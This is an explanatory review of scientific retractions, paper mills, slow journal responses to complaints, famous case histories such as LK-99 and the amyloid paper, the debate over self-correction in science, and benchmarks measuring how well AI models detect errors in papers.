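Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, counted 107 million works published in journals and conference proceedings from 1992 to 2021. Publishers have retracted about 31,000 of them, or roughly 3 per 10,000. The rate doubled about every 5.6 years over the period (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 6.0), reaching 12 per 10,000 among works published in 2021.

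Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) report a higher average of 11 retractions per 10,000 articles in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*. They studied 42 million articles published between 2000 and 2024 and listed in Web of Science, a more selective index. Their average is higher partly because the period includes 2022, which has the highest retraction rate so far, at about 41 per 10,000. Rates also vary by field, from about 3 per 10,000 in physics to 32 in electrical engineering and computer science.

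These figures group papers by the year they appeared, which is the right way to measure the risk that a given paper will be retracted. Grouping retractions by the year of the notice measures how much work editors did that year, and the two counts can move in different directions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, retractions by year of publication peaked in 2022, with nearly 12,000 papers since retracted. Retractions by year of notice peaked in 2023, with over 14,000 notices, followed by more than 9,000 in 2024. RetractBASE, an open database with somewhat different coverage, recorded 6,844 notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than the year before.

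The recent fall in notices does not show that papers have improved. Publishers issued several very large batches of retractions in 2023 and 2024, and the databases may not yet hold all the notices from 2025. Retractions have also fallen among papers published after 2022, but critics and editors have had less time to deal with those papers.

The same problem affects estimates of delay. Venturini and colleagues found that the median time from publication to retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years for those from the last decade, and took this as a sign of faster detection. Some of the fall occurs because their data end in October 2025. A retracted paper from 2021 cannot have taken more than about four years to be retracted, while one from 1992 could have taken 33.

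Mass retractions also distort retraction counts. In 2021, the publisher Wiley bought Hindawi, which ran a large group of open-access journals. Wiley later retracted nearly 11,000 suspected fake papers and closed 19 journals over two years. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared ten publishers' records from 1997 to early 2026. Hindawi had published less than 1% of their papers but accounted for 25% of their 46,087 retractions. Without Hindawi, the combined rate falls from about 11 retractions per 10,000 papers to about 8. A sharp rise in one year can therefore be due entirely to one publisher starting to clear out its journals.

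The Hindawi retractions do not explain the long-term trend, however. When Venturini and colleagues left out papers published after 2017, and with them most of the recent surge, the doubling time was still 5.8 years. They cannot tell how much of the rise comes from worse papers and how much from better detection. Software for finding copied text and duplicated images has improved, and many more people now look for problems, so the number of retractions would probably have grown even if the share of bad papers had stayed the same.

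### Misconduct, paper mills and honest error

Retraction notices are often vague about what went wrong. At IEEE, a large engineering society, 9,526 of 10,094 notices gave little or no information. The database run by Retraction Watch, a group that tracks retractions, assigns each retraction at least one of 111 reason codes. In Oppenlaender's comparison, 39% of retractions cited problems with results or conclusions, 31% plagiarism and 26% concerns about data. The code for unreliable results doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from fraud.

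When the reason for a retraction is clear, it is usually some form of cheating. In RetractBASE, the largest categories are fake peer review (17% of records), manipulation of data or images (11%) and plagiarism (7%). Methodological flaws account for only 2%.

Honest errors can be common even if few lead to retraction, because editors deal with many of them through corrections. Editors also have little reason to act on a chance false positive, especially after only one failed replication. Retraction records therefore contain few of the errors that replication projects are designed to find.

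Much of the growth in retractions comes from paper mills, businesses that produce fake manuscripts in bulk and sell places on the author list. They often work from templates, changing only the technical terms from one paper to the next. Some also rig peer review. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* who had accepted improbably many papers that were later retracted or publicly criticized, or whose own submissions often went to such editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it retracted. The second figure is high partly because the researchers used retractions to choose the editors. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, which is harder to explain as carelessness.

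The same researchers followed a broker called ARDA, which advertises journals where it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the index Scopus dropped some of the journals, ARDA replaced them. One journal on HIV/AIDS care published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Better reviewers would not help much at such a journal, because the people running it are not trying to keep bad papers out.

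Retractions have not kept pace with suspected paper-mill articles. Publishers had retracted 8,589 (29%) of the 29,956 that Richardson and colleagues could trace. The number of suspected articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the literature as a whole doubled every 15 years. Some of the growth in suspected articles must reflect more people searching for them.

Nobody knows how many paper-mill papers exist. Luís Amaral and his team estimate that there may be 100 times as many as they have identified, according to The New York Times (2025), which would be about three million. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of just over 400,000 suspected papers in the past 20 years.

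Scancar and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones, then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9%, as similar to paper-mill articles. They stress that this similarity is statistical and does not prove misconduct.

The model's flags are uncertain because it was right about 91% of the time in testing. If it wrongly flagged even 5% of genuine papers, about half of its flags would be false alarms. The genuine examples also came mostly from elite journals and Nordic institutions, so the model may have partly learned to recognise routine work. Still, publishers had retracted only 2,270 papers in the same collection for being paper-mill products. Even if only one flag in ten is right, more than nine in ten paper-mill papers in the collection have not been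 retracted.

### Why publishers' rates differ so much

In Oppenlaender's comparison, Hindawi's retraction rate is about 80 times Elsevier's.

| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.8 | 651 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 |
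| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.5 | 758 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.5 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 |

A publisher's retraction rate is the share of its papers that deserve retraction multiplied by the share of those it retracts, plus any sound papers it retracts by mistake. Suppose 2% of papers at each of two publishers deserve retraction. If one publisher retracts one in 50 of those, its rate is 4 per 10,000, about the same as Elsevier's. If the other retracts them all, its rate is 200 per 10,000. A reader who took a lower rate as a sign of quality would trust the publisher that failed to retract most of its bad papers.

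The history of particular publishers suggests that the second factor matters a great deal. Hindawi's retraction rate rose sharply after Wiley investigated its journals, though the fake papers were already in them. ACM, a society for computer scientists, has a catalogue that starts before 1997 but no recorded retraction before 2020. Of its 354 retractions, 348 cite compromised peer review, nearly all from two conference proceedings that it retracted in 2021. None cites plagiarism, though a publisher of more than 600,000 papers has probably had at least one serious case. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high" and keeps some removed papers in an archive that outsiders cannot see.

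Publishers use different notices for similar doubts. SAGE has issued 1,217 retractions and 467 expressions of concern, while ACM has issued one expression of concern. Comparing retractions alone understates how active a publisher is if it warns readers early.

For the same reasons, a publisher's retraction rate is not a useful estimate of how often its papers are wrong. Audits in some fields have found serious problems in several per cent of papers, at least ten times the overall retraction rate.

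### Corrections

Corrections are harder to count than retractions, because no database covers them as thoroughly. Richardson and colleagues measured them in six areas of RNA biology, where journals corrected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers. In research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, about 0.1% of papers were retracted, so corrections were around 20 times as common. But in two areas that paper mills favour, retractions peaked at about 4%, above the correction rate. The researchers think honest mistakes are unlikely to explain this.

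A correction can fix anything from a misspelt name to a wrong result, so these rates do not measure how often journals repair errors that matter. Corrections also do not seem to be faster than retractions. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the median time from a complaint about a trial to the journal's first correction is 22 months. In their own sample, the median time from publication to retraction was 21 months, but a quarter of retractions took more than seven years.

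### What happens when critics report errors

The records so far describe only cases in which a journal acted. To find out how often journals fail to act, someone has to start with the complaints. Shivantha and colleagues did this with their own. Between November 2017 and April 2024 they wrote to journals about 891 papers, mostly clinical research in women's health, that showed signs of untrustworthy data. Some had implausible results, for example, while others had copied text or did not match their trial registration. By the end of April 2024, the outcomes were as follows:

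| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 152 | 17% |
| Expression of concern | 75 | 8% |
| Correction | 6 | 1% |
| Investigation closed without action | 30 | 3% |
| No decision yet | 628 | 70% |

Only 13% of the complaints led to a decision within a year. Allowing for the cases still open, Shivantha and colleagues estimate a median wait of 38 months. In 2023, a UK parliamentary committee recommended that publishers respond within two months.

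The 70% looks worse than it is because many of the complaints were recent. But of the 187 papers that the critics reported in 2021, 96 still had no decision in April 2024, at least 28 months later. Outcomes also varied by journal. The *European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care* retracted 18 of the 24 papers reported to it, while *Contraception* had decided none of its 11 cases.

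The critics were evaluating how journals responded to their own complaints, so it matters how many of those complaints were justified. Of the 263 cases that journals decided, 86% ended in a retraction or an expression of concern. Editors may have dealt with the clearest cases first, which would make the remaining complaints weaker. Shivantha and colleagues doubt this and describe several simple cases that remain unresolved. Even if every undecided complaint were wrong, a quarter of all the reported papers would have needed a notice. These figures may not apply to complaints in general, because about three quarters of the papers came from Egypt and the critics had searched the earlier work of authors they already suspected.

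Journals answer enquiries about published trials more readily than they reach decisions on them. *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* reports on enquiries to 12 journals about 23 trials they had published, some sent by academics and others by a journalist. Ten journals replied, after a median of 21 days, and eight said they were investigating. Three promised to follow up, but none did so within five months.

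Critics can also send a letter for publication, so that readers may see the objection. The COMPare project checked trials in five leading medical journals for misreported outcomes and submitted 58 correction letters, of which the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, the *BMJ* published all of its letters as online comments, and *The Lancet* printed most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days.

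A formal reply may also leave the question open. Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2023), in *Responses to concerns raised about publications don't address the concerns raised*, reported a group of trials on muscle and joint pain whose baseline data did not look consistent with proper randomisation. They say the journals addressed none of their concerns and decided to take no action on most of the trials. This is the critics' account of the dispute, and the journals may have had reasons they did not give.

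### Whether readers notice

A notice helps only if people see it and act on it. In May 2024, *BMJ Public Health* published a paper on deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some newspapers reported it as evidence that vaccines had killed people. About a month later, the journal attached an expression of concern saying that the study showed no such link. Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* (2026) reports that a witness at a US Senate hearing still used the paper to connect vaccines with deaths. The journal retracted the paper in August 2026, more than two years after a researcher cited in it had raised problems.

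Researchers often seem to miss retractions. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* describes an analysis of open-access biomedical articles that found about 13,000 citations to already retracted papers. More than 94% of these citations did not mention the retraction. An author can have good reason to cite a retracted paper, for example to criticise it, but of 238 citations to retracted papers examined in *Post retraction citations in context*, only 5% were negative and 83% were positive. The sample was small and covered only a few papers.

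Citations to any paper eventually decline, so a drop after retraction could reflect the paper's age. Studd, Avenell, Grey and Bolland (2026) addressed this by comparing papers with and without notices. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes their study of 172 papers on clinical trials by one Iranian nutrition researcher, all of which critics had reported to journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23, attached expressions of concern to 38 and published other notices on 41, leaving 70 with no notice. Citations rose and fell in much the same way in every group, and the notices had little or no visible effect.

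The information scientist Jodi Schneider told Retraction Watch that one author's papers may not be typical, although these trials had appeared in 65 journals. A more serious limitation is that the notices came an average of five years after publication, while citations normally peaked after about four to five years. By then most of the papers were already established in reviews and databases. The study is good evidence that late notices do little, but it does not show whether prompt notices would do more.

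Many researchers probably never see a paper's retraction notice. Studd and colleagues point out that two publishers had posted warnings on article web pages, but the warnings did not reach the indexes researchers search. Someone who saved a copy before the retraction would normally get no warning either.

A failed replication is even easier to miss than a retraction, because it appears as a separate paper, often in another journal, and editors do not usually attach a notice to the original. If retractions have so little effect on citations, failed replications are unlikely to have much more, except among specialists who follow the debate.

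### Retracted trials in systematic reviews

Continued citation of a retracted trial does most harm when it changes what doctors believe about a treatment, which can happen when a systematic review includes the trial in a meta-analysis. Xu and colleagues found that 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials they studied had been used in the calculations of 847 systematic reviews. For 38% of these reviews, at least one of the trials had already been retracted before the review appeared, and a search of a retraction database would have found the retraction. For the others, the retraction came later. Most of the affected reviews have never been corrected.

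Xu and colleagues then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials:

- In 8.4% the estimated effect changed direction.
- In 16.0% the result gained or lost statistical significance.
- In 15.7% the size of the effect changed by more than half.

About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance after the retracted trials were removed. This is only partly reassuring, because the typical meta-analysis contained just one retracted trial among about six. On the other hand, removing any trial, even a sound one, makes an estimate less precise, so some results would have lost significance anyway. In one extreme case, a review combined 19 trials comparing two drugs for nausea, 16 of which were later retracted. One drug seemed clearly better when all 19 trials were included, but the remaining three showed no clear difference.

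The researchers also found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that cited reviews whose conclusions had changed substantially. The guidelines' recommendations were not necessarily wrong. One on nausea after surgery, for example, cited the review of the two drugs but did not use its comparison of them. Other guidelines have depended on a retracted trial. Shivantha and colleagues describe one guideline, on a device used in caesarean births, whose advice changed only after a journal retracted the main trial, five years after critics first raised concerns.

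Paper mills seem to have had less influence on reviews so far. *Beyond genuine collaboration* cites a finding that about 0.15% of systematic reviews published from 2013 to 2024 directly cited a retracted paper-mill article. But this count leaves out the suspected articles that publishers haven't retracted, which make up more than two-thirds of the total.

Unretracted trials may be the larger problem. In a study described by Shivantha and colleagues, Alfirevic and colleagues applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in 18 reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. They judged that 95 of the trials, a quarter, should be excluded, which led to important differences in the conclusions or implications of six reviews. A checklist can wrongly exclude honest but badly reported trials, so the true share of untrustworthy trials may be lower. But reviewers who rely only on retraction notices will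 include every bad trial that a journal has not yet dealt with. In the women's health cases, journals had not yet dealt with most of the bad trials.

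## Case histories and the dispute over whether science corrects itself

Retraction records give the date a journal acted, but specialists may have stopped believing the result years earlier. Individual cases can show who found an error, how they found it and when others could learn of it. Two of the four cases below took less than a year to resolve, and the other two took about 15 and 18 years.

### Faster-than-light neutrinos

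In September 2011, physicists on OPERA, a particle detector under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Light needs about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 km, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by about one part in 40,000. The team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrino events, which made chance an unlikely explanation.

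Most physicists suspected a mistake, because the result conflicted with relativity and with observations of an exploding star in 1987. Neutrinos from that star, about 168,000 light years away, reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light.

That autumn the team repeated the measurement with very short pulses of neutrinos, which made each departure time clearer, and got the same result. The repeat ruled out one suspected error but missed the actual one because it used the same timing equipment. In February 2012 the team disclosed that it had found a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which delayed a timing signal and made the neutrinos appear to arrive early. A clock fault had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

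A rival detector in the same laboratory, ICARUS, had caught seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. In March 2012, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that these had travelled at the speed of light, within the margin of error. In July, ten months after the announcement, OPERA's physicists corrected *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), which now gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light. The team also took new data in 2012 with a beam set up for the purpose, and the anomaly did not return, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*.

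### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, a group in South Korea posted preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry current without resistance, and all known ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. The group reported a sharp drop in resistance near 104 °C and posted a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

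The recipe needed only common ingredients and a furnace, so laboratories in several countries tried it within days and posted their results online. Some saw the same drop in resistance. Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois, recognised the temperature of the drop as the one at which copper sulphide, a by-product of the recipe, changes its structure. A Beijing group then measured copper sulphide directly and found a similar drop. Researchers in Stuttgart grew crystals of LK-99 without the impurity, and these were insulators. Ordinary magnetism could explain the floating.

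By mid-August, less than four weeks after the preprints appeared, most specialists considered the question settled. The Korean group continued to defend its claim, so the correction appears in other people's papers and the original carries no notice.

### The amyloid paper

Alzheimer's disease involves clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-β. In March 2006, *Nature* published *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*, by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and elsewhere. The team studied mice that lose their memory in middle age without losing brain cells, and attributed the memory loss to one small clump, which they named Aβ*56. The evidence included western blots, images in which proteins appear as dark bands.

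Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that many researchers tried and failed to replicate the finding, and that most did not publish their attempts. Dennis Selkoe's group at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did publish, reporting in two 2008 papers that it could not find Aβ*56 in human brain tissue or spinal fluid.

The images came under suspicion much later. Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, was working on a contract to examine claims about an unrelated drug when he came across complaints about Lesné's figures on PubPeer. He looked further and flagged figures in 20 of Lesné's papers, ten of which involved Aβ*56. He alerted the National Institutes of Health and the journals in January 2022, and the news section of *Science* published an investigation that July.

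*Nature* retracted the paper on 24 June 2024, 18 years after publication and about two and a half years after Schrag's complaint. Its *Retraction Note* (2024) describes splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool in the figures, and says that the data could not be verified from the records. Ashe and five other authors agreed with the retraction. Lesné disagreed, and one author did not reply.

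The retraction withdrew the paper's evidence for Aβ*56 but did not prove that the molecule does not exist. Ashe told Alzforum in 2022 that staff in her laboratories regularly detected it in some mice. She also described it as unstable and easy to miss, which makes other researchers' failures to detect it hard to interpret.

### The arsenic bacterium

All known life uses phosphorus, including in the backbone of DNA. On 2 December 2010, *Science* published online a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues describing a bacterium from Mono Lake in California that could apparently use arsenic instead. Critics objected almost at once that the arsenic salts in the experiment contained traces of phosphate, and that the team had not purified the DNA enough to show that the arsenic was part of it.

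About six months later *Science* published eight technical comments with the authors' response. In 2012 it published two studies by groups that had grown the bacterium themselves. The studies suggested that the bacterium tolerates arsenic extremely well but does not depend on it to live or reproduce, according to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*.

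The journal still did not retract the paper, because at the time its editors retracted papers only for manipulated data. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) dates the change of mind to no later than October 2024, when a reporter working on a profile of Wolfe-Simon contacted the journal. The journal retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. The editor, Holden Thorp, said that its standards for retraction had expanded to include papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions, even without misconduct.

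Most of the authors objected. One of them, Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that the team had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the 2012 studies had not faithfully repeated the team's original conditions. He argued that if disputed interpretations were grounds for retraction, journals would have to withdraw half the literature. Bruce Alberts, the editor in 2010, replied that the authors had had many years to do the obvious experiments that could have answered their critics. He wanted journals to retract clearly incorrect papers more often, because they waste the time of scientists who believe them.

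### Why some corrections came sooner

| Case | Probable source of error | Main public evidence against the claim | Formal notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos | Bad cable connection, faulty clock | 5 to 6 months | Corrected paper after 10 months |
| LK-99 | Copper sulphide impurity | Under 4 weeks | None |
| Amyloid | Manipulated images | 2 years for failed searches, 16 for the images | Retraction after 18 years |
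| Arsenic | Contamination | 6 months for critiques, under 2 years for new experiments | Retraction after almost 15 years |

The retraction in the arsenic case was slow, but by the summer of 2011 anyone who looked up the paper could read eight expert objections to it in the same journal. In the amyloid case, both the published objections and the retraction came slowly.

Some of these claims were easier to test than others, which explains part of the difference. A laboratory could make LK-99 in a few days. Neutrino experiments are very expensive, but the beam and the rival detector already existed, so a second measurement cost little extra. Testing Aβ*56 meant keeping genetically altered mice until middle age and then looking for a molecule that might be unstable. A laboratory that found nothing could not easily tell whether the claim was false or its own technique was poor.

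Access to materials and data also mattered. The Korean group published its recipe, and outside scientists could obtain the arsenic bacterium. By contrast, checking the 2006 paper for altered blots required the raw images, and Jürgen Götz, who had co-written a later paper with Lesné, was surprised that these no longer existed. He told Alzforum that even a collaborator can hardly tell from a PDF whether someone has altered a blot.

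Rivals also had more to gain in the quick cases. A laboratory that confirmed or refuted room-temperature superconductivity would be noticed either way, whereas one more failure to find Aβ*56 would be a minor negative result. But the arsenic paper had motivated critics, shared material and fairly simple tests, and its retraction still took almost 15 years. Those conditions help scientists refute a claim, but formal retraction depends on the journal's rules and on whether somebody keeps asking for it.

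None of this ensures that the most harmful errors are corrected first. Few people had relied on the neutrino or superconductor claims when those claims collapsed. The amyloid paper had 16 years to influence other work, although researchers disagree about how much it did. Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen doubted that the field would have developed differently without it, and Ashe pointed out that no clinical trial had targeted this type of clump. Still, laboratories spent time looking for these clumps, and a figure from the paper reappeared in a 2011 article in *Neurobiology of Aging*. The journal did not retract that article until March 2026, according to Ars Technica's *What’s the deal with Alzheimer’s disease and amyloid?* (2026). The journal's *Retraction notice* (2026) cites the duplicated figure.

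These four famous cases show what can speed up or delay correction, but not how long it usually takes or how often it happens. Experts were suspicious of three of the claims from the start, because the neutrino and arsenic claims contradicted well-established physics or chemistry and LK-99 would have been the first superconductor of its kind. All four claims also attracted far more attention than an ordinary paper. And the list necessarily leaves out errors that nobody has found.

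### Correction by silent abandonment

Science could correct itself even though few papers are ever retracted. In its strongest form, the claim that it does so is that scientists correct errors mainly by trying to use earlier results. Respectful Insolence's *Is there a reproducibility crisis in biomedical research* (2016), a post on a medical blog, describes repeating the original experiments as the first step in building on any finding. If the repeat fails, the laboratory drops the idea. Important results get many such tests, and a false result that nobody uses does little damage. On this view, journals can leave most false papers unretracted while specialists stop believing them.

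Scientists have long defended their profession by saying that science corrects itself. *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity*, a study of four decades of discussion in *Science* and *Nature*, quotes a 1981 statement that an experiment that seems significant "will be repeated and retested in numerous ways". By 1983 *Nature* had conceded that retesting would not expose every fraud, and certainly not in the short run.

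*Fly immunity*, by Westlake, David and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of silent abandonment. It describes a project that lists the main claims of 400 older articles on how fruit flies fight infection and checks them against later work. They write that when a claim in the field is known to be wrong, later articles discreetly contradict it, or researchers discuss it informally or ignore it. Experts generally know which claims these are, but newcomers may waste time on them. Because Westlake, David and colleagues work in the field, their account is good testimony that this process exists, but it does not establish how many false claims the process catches.

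The amyloid case also fits this description. Alzforum found few if any later papers on Aβ*56 from outside Ashe's and Lesné's laboratories, which suggests that most of the field had moved on. Colin Masters of the University of Melbourne called the affair a good example of science correcting itself. His view is reasonable if correction means that specialists stopped pursuing the finding. But the retraction resulted from the work of an outsider who was investigating something else, not from the specialists' failed experiments.

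Fanelli (2018), in *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis*, argues that fabrication, bias and false findings are real problems but do not distort most of the literature in any discipline. One analysis he cites put the share of false discoveries in leading medical journals at 14%, though he acknowledges criticism that such methods may underestimate the problem. He also reviews research finding that early, promising results shrink in many meta-analyses as later studies accumulate, but hold up in many others. He thinks this is what one should expect if science is working.

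Some of his evidence now looks weaker. He saw no sign that misconduct was growing, but the number of suspected paper-mill articles has since grown much faster than the literature as a whole. He also read the early replication projects as reassuring or inconclusive, which is harder to defend now that about half of the papers in SCORE have failed to replicate. More importantly, much of his argument is that most findings were right in the first place. That would make correction less urgent, but it would not show that the remaining errors get corrected.

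### What correction depends on

Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, sorted published discoveries in psychology by whether they were true and whether anyone had tried to replicate them. He assumed that researchers try to replicate about 4%. On that assumption, 43% were true but unconfirmed, and 53% were false findings that nobody had tried to replicate, which he called "unchallenged fallacies". Replications had shown at most 1% to be false.

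The 53% depends on the assumption that only one in ten tested hypotheses is true. With the 35% power he used, 56% of significant results would then be false. Fanelli considers such pessimistic assumptions unrealistic, because most research builds on earlier theory and evidence. If half of tested hypotheses were true, 12.5% of significant results would be false, and unchallenged fallacies would make up about 12% of discoveries instead of 53%. The two authors therefore disagree mostly about how many errors there are to correct. The share of discoveries that anyone tests stays at 4% under either assumption.

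Ioannidis leaves out unpublished checks, which are central to the argument for silent abandonment. But he gives reasons to doubt that laboratories will always find errors by building on each other's work. Replications often come from the original researchers or people who share their theory, and so can repeat the original bias. He also notes that refutations are most attractive to publish when the claim is famous and the test is quick. LK-99 is almost a perfect example, but most papers are neither famous nor quick to test.

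He also does not accept working aeroplanes and computers as proof that the system is healthy. They show that some results are right, but not what proportion are wrong, and that proportion can rise even as useful discoveries accumulate.

Vazire and Holcombe (2021) argue that journal peer review and institutional committees have proved inadequate for correcting errors. They propose judging each field by signs that outsiders can verify: whether researchers work transparently, so that others can find errors, and whether the field subjects its claims to critical appraisal. A field that lacks these signs has not earned the credibility that people tend to give science in general. On this view, self-correction can vary by field and is not a property of all science.

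Incentives are the main reason to doubt that science corrects itself automatically. In a passage quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2014), Holcombe wrote that as competition for space in prestigious journals grew, confirming or correcting other people's discoveries "became a losing proposition". For *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), Rohrer and colleagues collected statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings, and surveyed researchers in several disciplines. They found that such loss of confidence was surprisingly common but rarely became public. Private doubts may stop a researcher from pursuing a finding, but they don't help anyone else.

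### What an outsider can infer

A doctor, a journalist or a scientist from another field may have to decide whether to trust a paper that nobody has publicly contradicted. Both sides of the dispute imply that the absence of a retraction means little. They disagree about how much it should reassure the reader that the paper has stood for years.

A rough calculation shows how unpublished failures affect whether science corrects itself. Suppose that five laboratories try to build on a false finding. Each has a 50% chance of recognising that the finding is false, and each publishes one in ten of the failures it recognises. There is a 97% chance that at least one laboratory will recognise the error, but only a 23% chance that at least one will publish its failure.

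A specialist who hears about every failure, and has heard of none for this finding, can be 97% confident that it is true. An outsider who sees no published failure can be only 56% confident, barely more than before anyone tested it. Scientific self-correction has therefore worked much better for the specialist than for the outsider. Real specialists do not hear about every failure, so the gap is probably smaller, but it will exist wherever people share failures privately.

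A high citation count does not show that a finding has been confirmed. Other papers had cited the amyloid paper more than 2,000 times by 2022, and a reader could easily have taken that as confirmation. Selkoe's published failures would have been hard to find because neither paper mentions Aβ*56 in its title. Successful experiments by independent groups are more informative than citations if those experiments would have failed had the claim been false. Thousands of laboratories use CRISPR, for example, and they would soon notice if it did not cut DNA. The argument that use corrects errors is strongest for findings like this.

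It helps much less with a new paper, or with an old one that nobody has needed to build on. For those papers, the signs that Vazire and Holcombe recommend are more useful, because a reader can check as soon as a paper is published whether its data are open and whether the journal publishes criticism. Open data let others look for errors but don't show that anyone has. Published criticism can be wrong, but a reader can weigh it against the authors' reply, as readers of the arsenic paper could from 2011.

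Otherwise an outsider may have to ask several specialists, preferably including some with no stake in the claim, and they may not be willing to talk. Even after the accusations were public, some of the researchers who told Alzforum they had failed to replicate the amyloid finding would say so only off the record.

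## Tests of AI systems as reviewers

Studies of AI reviewers often seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. Some count the known errors a model finds in a paper. Others test whether judges prefer its review to a person's, or compare its verdict with the editors' decision. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, on papers with planted errors. The model found fewer than 3% of the errors.

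### The first detection benchmarks

In May 2025, Son, Hong and colleagues released SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in research papers (*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*). They started with papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv and with criticisms posted on PubPeer. They kept a criticism only if it pointed to a specific place in the paper, readers could check it without outside data, and the authors had admitted the mistake. This left 91 errors in 83 papers, including 37 in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 numbers that did not match between the text, tables and figures.

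Ten models received the text and images of each paper and listed every error they could find, with its location. A reported error counted as correct if its location matched a known error and another model, GPT-4.1, judged that both descriptions referred to the same mistake. All other reports counted as false alarms. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors, but only 6.1% of its reports counted as correct.

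The 6.1% figure is probably too low. Most of the papers had a single known error, and the scoring counted any other flag as wrong. Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the models had found real errors outside the list. But in the later GPT-5 audit of machine-learning papers, the checkers confirmed 83% of the flags they examined, often several in one paper. That system was newer and filtered its own flags, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, SPOT is a better guide to how many known errors the models missed than to how often their flags were wrong.

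*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) used planted errors instead. The researchers took papers accepted that year by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 rewrite passages so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held. After filtering out trivial changes, they had 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Each of five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 had the right passage in its top ten for 39.1% of the errors and in its top three for 19.2%. The other four models had it in their top ten for between 19.8% and 35.2%. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the test does not measure how much time a reader would waste on them.

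These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is "evidence about that model on that date".

### Detection in 2026

The best systems in more recent tests found well over half of the planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several leading models and two commercial review tools. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from leading journals and tested four models.

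| Test | Errors | Best system found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 real errors in 83 papers | 21% | 94% of flags, if the list of errors was complete |
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | 713 planted | 39%, with ten guesses | Not counted |
| Hamroun, October 2026 | 200 planted, one per article | 60.5% | Disputed (see below) |
| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted in ten papers | 71% | Not measured |
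| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 357 planted in 30 papers | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | Under 10% for most systems |

The rows don't measure progress on a single task, because the papers and errors differ. SPOT's errors may also have been unusually hard to find, since the authors had missed them and, in many cases, reviewers had too. The weakest systems still missed most of the errors. The weakest of the four models in Hamroun's test found 17.0% of the flaws, and Litvak's weakest system found 30 of the 100 errors.

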